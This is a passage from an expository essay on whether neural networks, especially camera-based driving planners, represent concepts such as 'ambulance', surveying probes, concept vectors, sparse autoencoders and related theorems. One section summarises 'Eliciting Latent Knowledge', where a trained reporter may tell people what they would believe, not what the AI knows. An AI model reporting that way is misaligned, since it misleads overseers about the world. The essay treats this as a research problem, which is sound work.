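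Some of the entries were familiar. The model used patterns that mark borders to separate objects from their surroundings, and it judged depth from three kinds of cue that neuroscientists already knew from human vision. Other entries were odd. Some that helped to classify an image were what Fel and colleagues call "Elsewhere" concepts, which are active everywhere except on the object itself. An "Elsewhere" entry for ambulances would be active on the road, the sky and the other cars, so an engineer who saw only where it was active could easily conclude that the model was responding to the background. Ordinary words can describe the pattern ("everywhere but on the ambulance"), but nobody uses that category to recognise an ambulance.

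DINOv2 is a general vision model, not a driving system, and the dictionary is only one way of dividing up what it does. The dictionary accounts for a little over 88 per cent of the variation in the model's numbers. Simple versions of the technique find different entries each time they are run, so Fel and colleagues used a more stable version. They also found the entries less independent of one another than the technique assumes. They suggest that the model may instead place each patch near several typical cases at once, such as a typical rabbit, a typical brown and a typical fluffy texture. Buckner's question about artefacts also applies to the dictionary, because some of its strange entries may come from the method rather than the model.

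### Chess ideas that nobody had taught

A machine's concept may also be missing from human vocabulary because people have not thought of it yet. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for such concepts in AlphaZero, which became stronger than any human at chess by playing against itself, without studying human games.

They treated a concept as a direction in the network's activations, which is a particular weighting of the units in one layer. For each concept, they looked for a direction that fitted AlphaZero's choice of plan and used as few units as possible. They kept a direction only if it carried information found in AlphaZero's games but not in human ones, and if another AI agent that lacked the concept could learn it and use it in a task.

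They turned the remaining concepts into chess puzzles for four of the world's top grandmasters. In one position, most players would use a rook to capture on the right side of the board. AlphaZero instead moves its queen back to regroup its pieces on the other side. After studying examples of AlphaZero's moves, all four grandmasters became better at finding the moves it would choose.

The result shows that a person can sometimes acquire a machine's concept without having a name for it. It can't show that people could acquire all of a machine's concepts, because Schut and colleagues had removed those that their AI student failed to learn. The human students were also four of the people most likely to succeed, and they were compared only with their own earlier performance. The concepts may not have been entirely new, since Schut and colleagues report that they often combined familiar chess ideas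 in ways that went against the usual principles. A commentator might have been able to explain the queen move at length in existing chess terms.

### Coining a word

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, think that people should make up new words for machine concepts. They concede that it may be possible to describe any concept at length in existing words, but point out how awkward it would be to live without the word "house". Someone who has the word can also combine it with others, as in "houseboat". A good word is general enough to be used often and specific enough to be informative. A word for the exact arrangement of the chairs around a particular table would be too specific for most people to need.

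A new word can also prevent a mistake. Researchers found a unit in a language model that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and it became known as the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues would prefer a label such as "sentiment" with a small M for "machine", as a reminder that the unit probably differs from the human idea in ways nobody has worked out. If the engineer had called the flashing-light detector "ambulance-M", the examiner might have asked what the M meant.

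To show how a new word could work, they added one to the vocabulary of Gemma, a language model made by Google. A language model stores each word as a list of numbers. They adjusted only the new word's numbers, so the model behaved exactly as before when nobody used the word. They trained these numbers on pairs of answers, one that fitted the intended meaning and one that didn't.

Their first demonstration was a word for keeping to a requested length. When they asked the ordinary model for answers of 400 to 600 words, or of 600 to 1,000, none of its answers to the test questions were the requested length. With the new word in the request, many more were long enough. The second was a word for variety. When they asked the model to guess a number from 1 to 9, its guess was nearly always 5 or 7, so even 100 guesses had only about a 20 per cent chance of including a randomly chosen number. Ten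 random guesses would have a 69 per cent chance. The new word made the model's guesses much more varied.

Both words convey a human concept to a machine, but the examiner needs the machine's concepts conveyed to a human. A third experiment tried this. Gemma scored its own answers, and the researchers trained a word to stand for whatever it scored highly. Asked for a tiramisu recipe that was extremely good in this sense, Gemma wrote an effusive one. Asked for one that was extremely not good, it refused to give a recipe. On average, it scored the first kind of answer 3.8 out of 5 and the second kind 3.2, a modest difference. The researchers learned something about the model's standards by reading the answers, but they did not test whether anyone could then use the word to predict what the model would prefer.

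### Does a taught concept count as the user's?

The argument from contrast supported a requirement to use concepts that the person asking already has or can learn in the time available. Coining a word for her is one way to meet this requirement, though it would not meet a stricter one that allowed only the categories she already has. In the square, teaching her the word changes her reasoning along the bottom until the two routes agree.

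The looser requirement risks allowing anything. With enough practice on recordings, the examiner could probably learn to guess when block 42 was above 173. He would have a new category and could predict the stops, but he might not know why a high value was a good reason to stop.

Suppose engineers found a more useful feature, one that was active whenever traffic ahead began to move aside as it does for an emergency vehicle that is not yet in view. English has no single word for this, so the engineers might call it a "parting" and show the examiner a few clips. He could soon recognise partings for himself, ask "there was no parting, so why did it stop?", and see why a parting is a reason to slow down. A taught concept of this kind meets all the requirements set out in the earlier arguments for the user's concepts. A learned knack for block 42 helps him make predictions but gives him nothing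 to weigh when he asks whether the car was right to stop.

### Will different learners find the same concepts?

Teaching would be less necessary if machines came to share human concepts by themselves, but Hewitt and colleagues doubt this "automatic convergence". Language models have gone from barely coherent paragraphs to poetry and working code, and people who hope for convergence expect the remaining differences to disappear as models grow. Hewitt and colleagues reply that adversarial examples will probably persist, and that machines with superhuman abilities will have more concepts that people lack.

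Their reply is more convincing for chess than for driving. AlphaZero only had to win, and nothing in the rules required it to represent the board as people do. Traffic, however, is full of things that people designed for other people to recognise. An ambulance has a siren, flashing lights and bright markings so that people notice it, and a network trained on human driving learns from drivers who reacted to it as an ambulance.

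In *Natural Latents* (2025), Wentworth and Lorell give conditions under which convergence is certain. They consider two agents that make the same predictions about what can be observed but may explain it with different hidden variables, or latents. For example, an agent might infer the latent "an ambulance is coming" from a siren and flashing lights. The first condition is that the latent mediates between the observations, meaning that for someone who already knows whether an ambulance is coming, the siren gives no further information about the lights. The second is that the observations represent the latent redundantly, meaning that the siren and the lights are each enough on their own to show that an ambulance is coming.

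A simplified version of the argument shows why this guarantees a translation. Suppose a network has some other internal variable that also accounts for the connection between siren and lights, so that the two are unrelated once the variable's value is fixed. The siren and the lights each reveal whether an ambulance is coming. If that could still go either way while the network's variable stayed the same, the siren and the lights would vary together, which contradicts the assumption. So the network's variable must settle whether an ambulance is coming, and there is a rule for working out the answer from the variable's value. *Natural Latents* proves that the two conditions are both necessary and sufficient for such a guarantee.

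Real ambulances meet the theorem's conditions only some of the time. When one crosses with its lights and siren off, neither observation reveals it, so the guarantee fails in the same case where the match in the table failed. "Right of way" is harder still. Two junctions can look the same except for one sign, so that sign may be the only evidence of who has priority, and a concept that depends on a single observation is not redundant. A translation may still exist in these cases, but the theorem doesn't guarantee one.

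The theorem also assumes agents that predict what they will observe. A controller that learned only how hard to brake never had to predict a siren from flashing lights, and it could do its job with a variable that mixed ambulances with other reasons for stopping. *Natural Latents* suggests that systems with limited capacity will often represent natural latents if they have to predict some observations from others, but it bases this on intuition and doesn't prove it.

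### Finding the right match

Even when a translation is guaranteed to exist, *Natural Latents* leaves the agents with "the hard work" of discovering which words refer to which latents. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described how this could go wrong in "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" (2021). They imagined an AI that guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the security cameras will show. If a thief tampered with the cameras, the picture could still show a diamond after the real one was gone. The AI's internal state might reflect the theft, but its ontology, the set of things and categories it uses to model the world, might contain nothing that corresponds neatly to "diamond".

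One remedy is to train a second system, a reporter, to read the AI's internal state and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People would supply the correct answers for many training examples. But two different reporters would do equally well on these examples. One translates the AI's internal state into human terms. The other predicts what a person watching the cameras would believe and gives that answer. They differ only when the person would be wrong, and in those cases nobody can supply a correct answer. Christiano, Cotra and Xu considered a series of training methods that might favour the translator and found a way each could fail.

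A reporter for a driving network could go wrong in the same way. Suppose an ambulance is hidden behind a lorry, and the network has detected its blue light reflected in a shop window. People who label the recording see no ambulance and answer "no". The translator would answer "yes", and training would count that as an error, so the labels would favour the reporter that imitates people. Engineers can correct for this on a test track, because they know where they put the ambulance. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" is mainly about systems whose knowledge people cannot independently check, and the presence of an ambulance is usually easier to check than that.

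## What would show that a controller represents an emergency vehicle?

A network's reasons can be translated into the examiner's concepts only if the network has internal states that represent something. Some philosophers and engineers have argued that a controller can do its job without any internal state that represents something outside it. If that is true of driving, a network might stop for every ambulance without representing ambulances at all.

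### Control without representation

Tim van Gelder's example, from 1995, is the governor that James Watt used to keep steam engines at a steady speed. The engine turns a vertical spindle with two hinged arms, each carrying a heavy ball. When the engine speeds up, the arms swing up and out, and a linkage closes the valve that lets in steam. When it slows, the arms drop and the valve opens. Van Gelder denied that the angle of the arms represents the engine's speed. He took a representation to be something that stands in for a state of affairs and so enables a system to behave appropriately. He thought that calling the angle a representation added nothing, because equations for how the arms and the engine affect each other already explain everything the governor does.

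William Bechtel replied in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations* that the arms do stand in for the speed. Both men agreed about how the governor works, so their dispute was about what counts as a representation.

Brooks (1991), in *Intelligence Without Representation*, supported a similar view with working robots. He built them from units that ran in parallel, each connecting perception directly to action, with no central description of the world. One unit might keep a robot from hitting things while another made it wander. The robots moved around ordinary offices without supervision. Kirsh (1991), in *Today the earwig, tomorrow man?*, agreed that a "startling amount" of intelligent activity needs no concepts, but argued that there is a limit to what a creature without them can do.

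Braking for whatever crosses in front of the car is probably within that limit. Waiting for an ambulance that has just passed behind a lorry is harder, because the camera image no longer shows it. A controller that keeps waiting must still hold some trace of the ambulance, though the trace might represent only that something is coming.

### Must a good controller contain a model?

*Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) seemed to have ruled out control without representation two decades earlier. Conant and Ashby defined successful regulation as minimising the entropy of outcomes, which means making them as predictable as possible. If a car brakes for half the ambulances that cross its path and hits the other half, its outcomes have one bit of entropy. If it always brakes or always hits them, the entropy is zero. More generally, a regulator that responds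 to the same event in ways that lead to different outcomes could lower the entropy by favouring one of those outcomes. The simplest of the best regulators therefore has one fixed response to each event, and Conant and Ashby called this mapping from events to responses a model.

Conant and Ashby proved much less than their title suggests. The mapping can give the same response to every event, so a car that never moves could count as a model of the traffic around it. A car that hit every ambulance would also have perfectly predictable outcomes. They acknowledged that some equally successful regulators are not models, though they considered these unnecessarily complex.

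Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, proved a version of the theorem that covers every good regulator by changing what counts as a model. For each of the system's internal states, an observer works out the ways the world could be if the system is in that state and will keep succeeding, and attributes these to the system as its beliefs. The beliefs then change consistently as new input arrives. But they can be trivial, as with a doorstop, which has only one state, so an observer has to give it the same beliefs forever. Because the governor's arm angles vary with engine speed, it would fall somewhere between a doorstop and a detective, whose beliefs change with every clue. Virgo and colleagues stress that such a model belongs to the observer as much as to the system.

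Two other theorems require more of the controller. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) proved that if an agent still makes good decisions after someone changes how its surroundings work, its decisions contain enough information to reconstruct an approximate causal model of those surroundings. A network that had learned to stop when nearby cars stop would fail if other drivers started ignoring ambulances. A network that copes with this and every other change of the same kind must have learned to distinguish the ambulance from its effects on traffic.

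Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, considered an agent that can pursue many goals of up to n steps. Their proof relies on the agent's choices between goals. Suppose an engineer tells a car to approach the same junction ten times and to aim either for the other driver to give way at most r times or for him to give way more than r times. A capable car will pursue whichever is more likely. If it switches from the second goal to the first when r reaches 7, the engineer can infer from its choices alone that the other driver gives way about 70 per cent of the time.

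If the true probability of some change in the world is P, and the agent's chance of success is never more than a fraction δ below the best possible, the error in this estimate is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

If an outcome's true probability is 0.5, the behavior of an agent that performs as well as possible on goals of up to 51 steps gives an estimate of that probability within 0.1. In a small simulated world with 20 states and five actions, Richens and colleagues recovered fairly accurate models even from agents that failed completely at some goals. They also proved that an agent that optimizes only for the immediate results of its actions need not have learned such a model.

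How far these theorems apply to driving depends on their assumptions:

| Theorem | Main assumptions | Does a vision-based driving network meet them? |
|---|---|---|
| Conant and Ashby | The regulator makes outcomes as predictable as possible, in the simplest way | Training does not aim at this, and the model could be trivial |
| Virgo and colleagues | From some starting point, the system stays within acceptable limits for ever | Only in situations where it never fails |
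| Richens and Everitt | The agent decides well after any of a very large set of changes, and its decision does not alter its surroundings | No. Networks can fail after small changes, and braking affects other traffic |
| Richens and colleagues | The agent sees the complete state of a finite world with fixed rules, and can pursue many goals with several steps | No. Cameras miss hidden vehicles, and a network trained to copy braking has no choice of goals |

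Richens and Everitt expect their result to extend to decisions that change the surroundings. But a network that met all the assumptions would not have to contain a separate state for ambulances. Richens and colleagues point out that their theorem shows the agent's choices encode a model, not that the agent uses the model to plan. Engineers have to experiment on a particular network to find out what it represents.

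### Three criteria

Block 42 represents ambulances only if it carries information about them, the braking depends on that information, and the block can be wrong about them. Jacqueline Harding proposed these criteria for language networks in 2023, under the names information, use and misrepresentation, and *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) summarises them.

The third criterion is needed because information alone does not allow for error. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) explains that, in the philosopher Fred Dretske's sense, a state carries the information that an ambulance is present only if one is. A state triggered by a white van would therefore carry no information about ambulances, rather than false information.

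*Representation in large language models* (2025) argues for dropping this criterion. Harding wanted representation to explain a system's successes and misrepresentation to explain its failures, but the paper argues that neither explains anything on its own. It also objects that her criteria apply to one task at a time, which makes generalising harder. A state could count as representing ambulances when the car brakes but not when it chooses a lane. For driving, though, there are good reasons to keep both the criterion and the task-by-task testing. An accident investigator may need to say that the car mistook a van for an ambulance, and will want to know which of the car's decisions the mistake affected.

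The governor arguably meets all three of Harding's criteria. The angle of its arms carries information about speed, and the valve responds to the angle. If someone hung a weight on the arms, they would droop and the valve would let in more steam, even though the engine was already running fast enough. So a system can meet the criteria without anything resembling thought. A driving network very likely has some states that meet them, but it is much harder to say what those states represent.

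### Ambulances or large white vehicles?

If the activation of block 42 rises for both ambulances and white vans, it may represent ambulances and sometimes be wrong, or it may represent large white vehicles and always be right. We have to decide between these descriptions before we can apply the third criterion.

In *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), Nicholas Shea argues that what a state represents depends on the system's function. Roughly, a system has the function of producing an outcome if it does so reliably in varied circumstances, and if evolution, learning or some similar process has kept it doing so because of that outcome. A state represents the condition whose correlation with it explains how the system produces the outcome. If the network's function is to give way to ambulances, and training strengthened block 42 because its activity rose when ambulances appeared, then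 block 42 represents ambulances and its response to the van is an error.

But if the brake lights ahead predicted the recorded driver's braking just as well, a state that tracked brake lights would explain the network's success equally well. On Shea's account, engineers would therefore need to examine the training recordings as well as the network. They would need to know how often an ambulance appeared without other cars stopping for it.

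In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) think that what a system's outputs mean depends on facts outside the system, such as its causal history. They imagine a detector trained on photographs that people have sorted into stop signs and everything else. The detector may be responding to a complicated property of the pixels, which they call S and which human languages may have no way to express. S has to match the sorting for most of the training photographs, but it might not for new ones. Two networks trained on the same photographs can disagree about new cases.

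A few pieces of coloured tape might stop the detector from responding to a stop sign. Anyone who describes the detector purely by what it responds to cannot call this a mistake, because the taped sign may lack the property that triggers a response. Cappelen and Dever can call it a mistake if the detector's history ties its output to stop signs. The same goes for a detector trained on pictures that people had labelled "ambulance". A network trained only to copy braking has no such labels in its history, so it is less clear what would tie one of its states to ambulances.

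Explaining why the car braked requires knowing about the network's internal structure. Even if history settled that a certain state means "ambulance", the car might have braked because of a different state, and only an experiment on the network could show which state mattered. Cappelen and Dever find it tempting to conclude that a network's internal structure is irrelevant to explaining it, because people explain one another's actions without knowing how brains compute.

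### Reading the state with a probe

A probe tests whether a network's activations carry information about whether an image shows an emergency vehicle. Engineers record the activations for many images, label each image by whether it shows such a vehicle, and train a small classifier to predict the label from the activations. If the classifier does much better than chance on new images, the activations carry the information. But the rest of the network may not use that information. Richens and colleagues add that when people supply the labels, it can be unclear whether the knowledge is in the network, in the probe or in both together.

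A probe might also succeed by reading something that usually accompanies ambulances, such as flashing lights. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) addresses this problem in language networks by measuring how much better a probe can predict a property from the activations and a simple baseline together than from the baseline alone. For the car, the baseline could be whether any lights are flashing. If the lights alone gave the right answer for 90 per cent of test images, and the lights and activations together for 97 per cent, the activations would contain something about emergency vehicles beyond their lights. If both figures were 90 per cent, an apparently successful probe might only have been detecting lights.

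### Measuring the effect of a concept

Concept activation vectors, which Been Kim and colleagues introduced in 2018, connect a concept to the network's output. Engineers collect some images that show the concept and others that do not, and record the activations that each image produces in one layer. They train a classifier to divide the two sets of activations with a flat boundary. The concept's vector, v, has a length of 1 and points straight across the boundary towards the concept's side. The sensitivity of the output to the concept, for an image x with activations a, is

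S(x) = ∇h(a) · v.

The function h gives the braking strength for a given set of activations. The gradient ∇h(a) lists how fast the braking would change as each activation rose, and the dot means multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results.

Suppose the layer has only two units and v is (0.6, 0.8). For one image, the gradient is (0.5, −0.1), so the sensitivity is 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.22. Moving the activations by 0.1 in the direction of "ambulance" would raise the braking by about 0.022. For another image, the gradient is (−0.2, 0.1) and the sensitivity is −0.04, so the same movement would slightly reduce the braking. Kim and colleagues' score is the fraction of images with a positive sensitivity. If the sensitivity were positive for 80 out of 100 images in which the car brakes, the score would be 0.8.

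The score depends on the direction of each effect but not its size, so 80 tiny effects count as much as 80 large ones. Sensitivity also describes only small changes, so if an ambulance has already made the car brake as hard as it can, the gradient may be zero even though the ambulance caused the braking. If every ambulance in the collected images had its lights on, v may point towards flashing lights rather than ambulances.

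Engineers still use the first half of this method on language models. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025) calls it "input reading" and describes two alternatives. One searches for a direction that makes the outputs score highly for the concept. The other uses an algorithm to find features without labels, then matches them to concepts.

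### Changing the state

Engineers can test more directly whether the network uses the concept by changing the internal state and letting the rest of the network run. For example, they can remove the part of the activations a that lies along the concept's vector v, which leaves a − (a · v)v. If a is (2, 1) and v is again (0.6, 0.8), then a · v is 2 and the new activations are (0.8, −0.6). If the car then drives on when an ambulance approaches but still stops at red lights, its braking for ambulances depended on that part of the state.

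In the best-known example, researchers trained a network to predict legal moves in the board game Othello and found a pattern in its activations that corresponded to the position on the board. As Richens and Everitt describe, when the researchers altered this pattern, the network's predictions changed to match the altered position, even when that position was unlike any in its training.

A failed experiment of this kind is hard to interpret because another part of the network may carry the same information and keep the car braking. A successful one can also mislead, because the altered activations may be unlike any that a real image produces, and this alone may change how the car behaves. Engineers can check for this by making equally large changes in random directions, which should have much less effect if the result is sound.

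They also have to decide where in the network to look. In *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023), Timo Freiesleben reviewed the evidence and concluded that networks may learn both human and non-human concepts, but do not seem to store human concepts in single units. So a search for one "ambulance unit" could fail in a network that represents ambulances by a pattern across hundreds of units. A direction in the activations can capture some of these patterns. Others may be too irregular, so a failed probe does not prove that a network lacks the concept.

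### A test for "emergency vehicle"

Anyone testing whether a controller represents an emergency vehicle first has to define the term. An ambulance returning to its garage is an emergency vehicle by type, but in many places it has no special priority unless it is answering a call with its lights on. A controller might represent the vehicle's type, whether it is answering a call, or neither.

Suppose a probe has found a promising direction, and engineers have scaled the state's position along it to run from 0 to 1. They then build scenes on a test track in which some of the usual signs of an ambulance appear without the others. The readings below are invented to illustrate the reasoning.

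| Scene | Emergency vehicle by type? | Lights flashing? | Ambulance-sized van? | Other cars stopping? | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lit ambulance in traffic | yes | yes | yes | yes | 0.95 |
| Lit ambulance, no other cars | yes | yes | yes | no | 0.90 |
| Unlit ambulance | yes | no | yes | no | 0.55 |
| Unlit ambulance in a new livery | yes | no | yes | no | 0.45 |
| Tow truck with flashing beacons | no | yes | no | no | 0.35 |
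| White delivery van | no | no | yes | no | 0.15 |
| Cars stopping for a dog | no | no | no | yes | 0.10 |
| Empty road | no | no | no | no | 0.05 |

The most useful comparisons are between scenes that differ in one respect. When other cars stop, the score rises by only 0.05, whether or not there is an ambulance. Switching on an ambulance's lights raises it by 0.35. An unlit ambulance scores 0.40 more than a delivery van of the same size, and a quarter of that difference disappears when the ambulance has unfamiliar paintwork. So the state responds to a mixture of the type of vehicle and its lights, rather than just detecting flashing lights, large vans or stopping traffic.

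What the state represents depends on how later layers use it. If they make the car wait whenever the reading is above 0.7, the state works as a signal that an ambulance is on a call. If the threshold is 0.4 instead, it works as a signal that an ambulance of any kind is present. The same readings fit either description, so engineers can't determine what a state represents with a probe alone.

To test whether the controller uses the chosen direction, the engineers place the approaching vehicle far enough away that a driver would go ahead of a bus but wait for an ambulance with its emergency lights on. Suppose the car waits in 95 of 100 trials with the ambulance and 10 of 100 with the bus. After the engineers remove the state's component along that direction, the car waits for the ambulance in only 30 trials and still waits for the bus in 10. The difference shrinks from 85 trials to 20, so about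 three-quarters of it depended on this direction. Adding the component in the bus trials should make the car wait.

To test for misrepresentation, the engineers could borrow a film company's mock ambulance and switch on its lights. If the reading rises to 0.9 and the car waits, the car has made the same mistake Sarah would probably make. Calling it a mistake assumes that the state is supposed to indicate real emergency vehicles. The engineers would have to justify that assumption by appealing to what training selected the state for, as Shea proposes, or to facts outside the network, as Cappelen and Dever do.

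### Why the answer comes in degrees

No particular score on these tests marks the point at which representation begins. A state might distinguish ambulances from vans 97 per cent of the time by day and 70 per cent at night. It might account for three-quarters of the car's extra caution at junctions but almost none on motorways. If it were active for crossing ambulances but not for parked ones, it would fail a strict version of Evans's generality constraint.

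People's concepts also come in degrees. A child who calls every vehicle with flashing lights an ambulance has grasped part of the concept, and she can learn the rest without anyone knowing which day she acquired it. Her parents can still list the vehicles she gets wrong. Engineers can make the same kind of list for a network, and it will be more useful to the examiner than a verdict on whether the network "has" the concept.

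The list also shows which errors matter. One network might mistake tow trucks for ambulances, and another might miss ambulances in unfamiliar paintwork. Even if both made the same number of errors, the examiner would have good reason to prefer the first, because it would sometimes wait for a tow truck, while the second might block an ambulance.

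## What has been found inside vision-based driving networks?

Researchers have run some of these tests on working driving networks, mostly looking for lane edges, speeds, turns, traffic lights and cars ahead. An ambulance is a harder case because it seldom appears in recordings of ordinary driving, and because what it is doing matters as much as what it looks like.

### What PilotNet responded to

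PilotNet, which NVIDIA built to steer a car by camera, is the best-known early vision-based driving network. Its engineers trained it by imitation, pairing single images from a front camera with the human driver's steering, measured as 1/r, where r is the radius of the turn. They added images altered to look as if the car had drifted, paired with the steering that would return it to the middle of the lane. Nobody labelled lanes or cars in the images. *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (2020) reports that the engineers avoided "human-determined boundaries" between stages because they had seen information lost at hand-designed interfaces.

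*Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning Steers a Car* (Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues, 2017) mapped the parts of each image that most influenced PilotNet's steering. Five of the network's nine layers scan for patterns and produce grids of activations that keep the image's layout. The researchers averaged the grids in each layer, enlarged the average from the top layer to the size of the one below, and multiplied the two together. They repeated this down to the original image. A pixel is bright on the final map only if activations were high at that place in every layer.

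The bright areas of the map included lane markings and the bases of other cars, but not a pedestrian crossing line. On a road without markings, the parked cars along the edge were bright, and on another road the grass verge was. A partly hidden construction vehicle was also bright, although the researchers believed no such vehicle had appeared in the training images.

To check that these areas controlled the steering, the researchers took 200 images and moved only the bright areas and a 30-pixel margin around them sideways. The steering changed almost as much as when they moved the whole image. Moving everything else had much less effect.

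This is good evidence that PilotNet used those parts of the image. Bojarski and colleagues also made the stronger claim that it had learned to recognise relevant objects. But a network that detected only the boundary between road and not-road would also respond to lane markings, grass, the bases of parked cars and an unfamiliar construction vehicle. PilotNet only steered, so it could do its task largely without distinguishing an ambulance from a hedge in the same place. Of the three criteria for representation, the experiment supports only use. It does not establish what the network had information about, and it did not test for misrepresentation.

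### Why a map of pixels does not show a concept

Suppose a map for the network in the driving-exam story is brightest over the ambulance. The network may be responding to an ambulance, a large white vehicle, flashing lights or anything that crosses in front of it. The map at that junction would look much the same in all four cases, but the network's behaviour would differ between them when the next vehicle is a bus. *Driving the Wrong Way* (Motzkus and Bernhard, 2026) makes the general point that such maps show where a model focuses but not what it has learned to represent.

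A map can also highlight the wrong place. Motzkus and Bernhard warn that a unit may respond to the weather or the lighting, which have no particular location, or to the car's own speed, which is not in the image. In one of the networks they studied, the way the layers scanned the image tended to produce high values in the centre of the map, which could hide the real signal. An engineer might mistake such a bright patch for a response to the car ahead.

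### Speeds, turns and robot arms

*Words in Motion* (Taş and Wagner, 2024) examines the activations inside three networks that forecast where road users will go next. The networks receive the past positions and speeds of nearby road users, a map, and the state of the traffic lights, but no camera images. The results therefore show how a network can organise information about traffic after another system has handled perception.

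Taş and Wagner trained probes to read a road user's speed, acceleration, direction and type (such as pedestrian or vehicle) from the activations. In one network, a probe identified the right speed category 94.5 per cent of the time on data from Waymo and 75.3 per cent on another dataset. This is not surprising, since speed was among the inputs. Changing the activations was a more informative test. They calculated the typical difference between the activations for slow and fast road users, then added multiples of it to the network's activations. The forecast speeds changed almost in proportion to the multiple, and a multiple of −50 roughly halved them. In one example, raising a car's speed also changed its forecast route, and the new route still fitted the lanes.

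So these networks carried information about speed and used it. But an engineer could easily give a direction in their activations the wrong name. The direction from "pedestrian" to "vehicle" was only about 11 degrees away from the one from "slow" to "fast". Taş and Wagner had expected some similarity, because vehicles usually move faster than pedestrians. Someone who found only the first direction could have called it "vehicle" when "fast" would have fit nearly as well. A direction that engineers named "ambulance" might likewise turn out to be close to "fast" or "flashing".

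Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, changed internal features in robots rather than cars. Engineers build a vision-language-action model by taking a model trained on pictures and text and training it further to produce movements. Some driving systems now work this way too. The researchers matched individual units to the words that each one made more likely, and found groups related to ideas such as "slow" and "up". Most of the units they examined kept recognisable patterns after the extra training, even though the model no longer output words.

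They then raised the activations of selected groups. In simulation, the "fast" groups produced about 28 per cent more movement on average than the "slow" ones. With a real robot arm, "slow" gave the slowest movements and "low" gave the lowest lifts, but "fast" and "high" made little difference. Raising randomly chosen units also made little difference, which suggests that the successful changes did not come just from disturbing the network. Häon and colleagues warn that one group can mix "slow and careful" with "slow and stuck". These concepts describe the robot's own movement, so the experiment is better evidence about how a model might represent "brake gently" than about how it might represent an ambulance.

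Information can also be present in a robot model without guiding what the robot does. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026), probes could read the relevant information from the activations more than 99 per cent of the time, and the researchers traced the model's fault to a later stage, where it produced the action. In *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026), researchers shifted the activations of small driving models and looked for changes in the models' written descriptions of a scene, such as which side of the road a pedestrian was on. A change would show that the concept influenced the text, but the concept might still not affect how the car drives, so a test on descriptions would not reveal a fault like the one in the first paper.

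### Inside two kinds of camera-based planner

Fel and colleagues built their dictionary for the vision model DINOv2 with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rebuilds the first network's activations from a few patterns on a list. These patterns often match something a person can recognise, more often than single units in the original network do. Researchers have now applied the technique to driving.

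*Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues, 2026) studies a planner with a single front camera. It also receives the car's motion over the past four seconds and an instruction to go straight, left or right. It proposes 50 paths for the next five seconds and chooses the one it scores as best.

The patterns that tended to be active together formed four main groups, which matched slow straight driving, fast straight driving, left turns and right turns. The researchers formed these groups without using the planner's instructions. In 98.3 per cent of scenes, they could tell from the most active group which instruction the planner had received. But the instruction was one of the planner's inputs, so this shows only that it was still present in the last layer, not that the planner had recognised a turn from the picture.

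To find out how much the image mattered, Gagvani and colleagues ran 9,000 images with each of the three instructions and with two histories, one of a stationary car and one of a car moving at a steady speed. Differences between images alone accounted for 14.3 per cent of the variation in the patterns, and for another 18.5 per cent in combination with the other inputs. The remaining two-thirds or so did not depend on the image. These shares depend on which instructions and histories the researchers chose, but they show why a readable pattern in a camera-based planner need not be about anything on the road.

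The researchers also edited images to turn green lights red or to add stop signs or pedestrians, while keeping the other inputs the same. In one scene, turning the light red changed the planned path from driving on to a full stop and sharply changed a few of the patterns. If those patterns caused the stop, raising them directly should also make the planner brake. Across the three kinds of edit, the effect of raising a pattern matched the direction of the edit's effect in 61 per cent of cases, compared with about half expected by chance, and the correlation between the two effects was only 0.172. Many patterns that responded to a red light were therefore poor predictors of braking, at least individually. The planner may need several of them together to brake.

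One pattern, number 137, increased braking in every scene where the researchers raised it. But it might stand for the command to brake rather than for something the car should brake for. If so, an engineer who called it "red light" because it was active at red lights would be mistaking the planner's decision for its description of the scene. Sarah can separate the two, since she can see an ambulance and decide not to brake.

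The edits come close to a test of misrepresentation. There was no red light at the junction, only a picture of one, so a planner that stopped for it was wrong about the scene in the same way as a person shown the picture. A fuller test would include a red shop sign, or a stop sign printed on an advertisement, to find out which lookalikes also made the planner stop. None of the edits involved an emergency vehicle. The planner did slightly better than two rivals on a set of scenes labelled "special vehicle", but that score measures the paths it chose, not what it recognised. The researchers also tested it only on recordings, so its decisions never affected what the camera recorded next.

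Motzkus and Bernhard used sparse autoencoders to find patterns inside two other planners, GTRS and iPad. GTRS gives each possible path separate scores for avoiding collisions, staying on the road, obeying traffic lights and so on. This let them trace which patterns affected which scores. They named the patterns by looking at the scenes where each was most active. Several responded to a car ahead, and they differed according to its distance, type and colour.

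These "car ahead" patterns had a stronger effect on the collision marks when the path being scored would have hit the car in front. But one of them, number 58, also influenced the mark for obeying traffic lights. A car close in front often means a junction is nearby, and the planner had apparently learned to use that connection as well as the light itself, so it could be right about the light partly because of the car. In iPad, removing the rear camera's picture made no difference to the patterns at all, so that planner could hardly have represented an ambulance coming up from behind.

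The researchers then switched off three patterns in GTRS that influenced many of the marks, one of them apparently for the worse. The overall driving score rose from 0.496 to 0.593, and the car stayed on the road more reliably but made less progress. Motzkus and Bernhard had chosen the patterns for their effects rather than their meaning, so the result shows that engineers can sometimes improve a network without translating its variables into anyone's concepts. The result is strong evidence that the planner used the patterns, but it shows almost nothing about what they represented.

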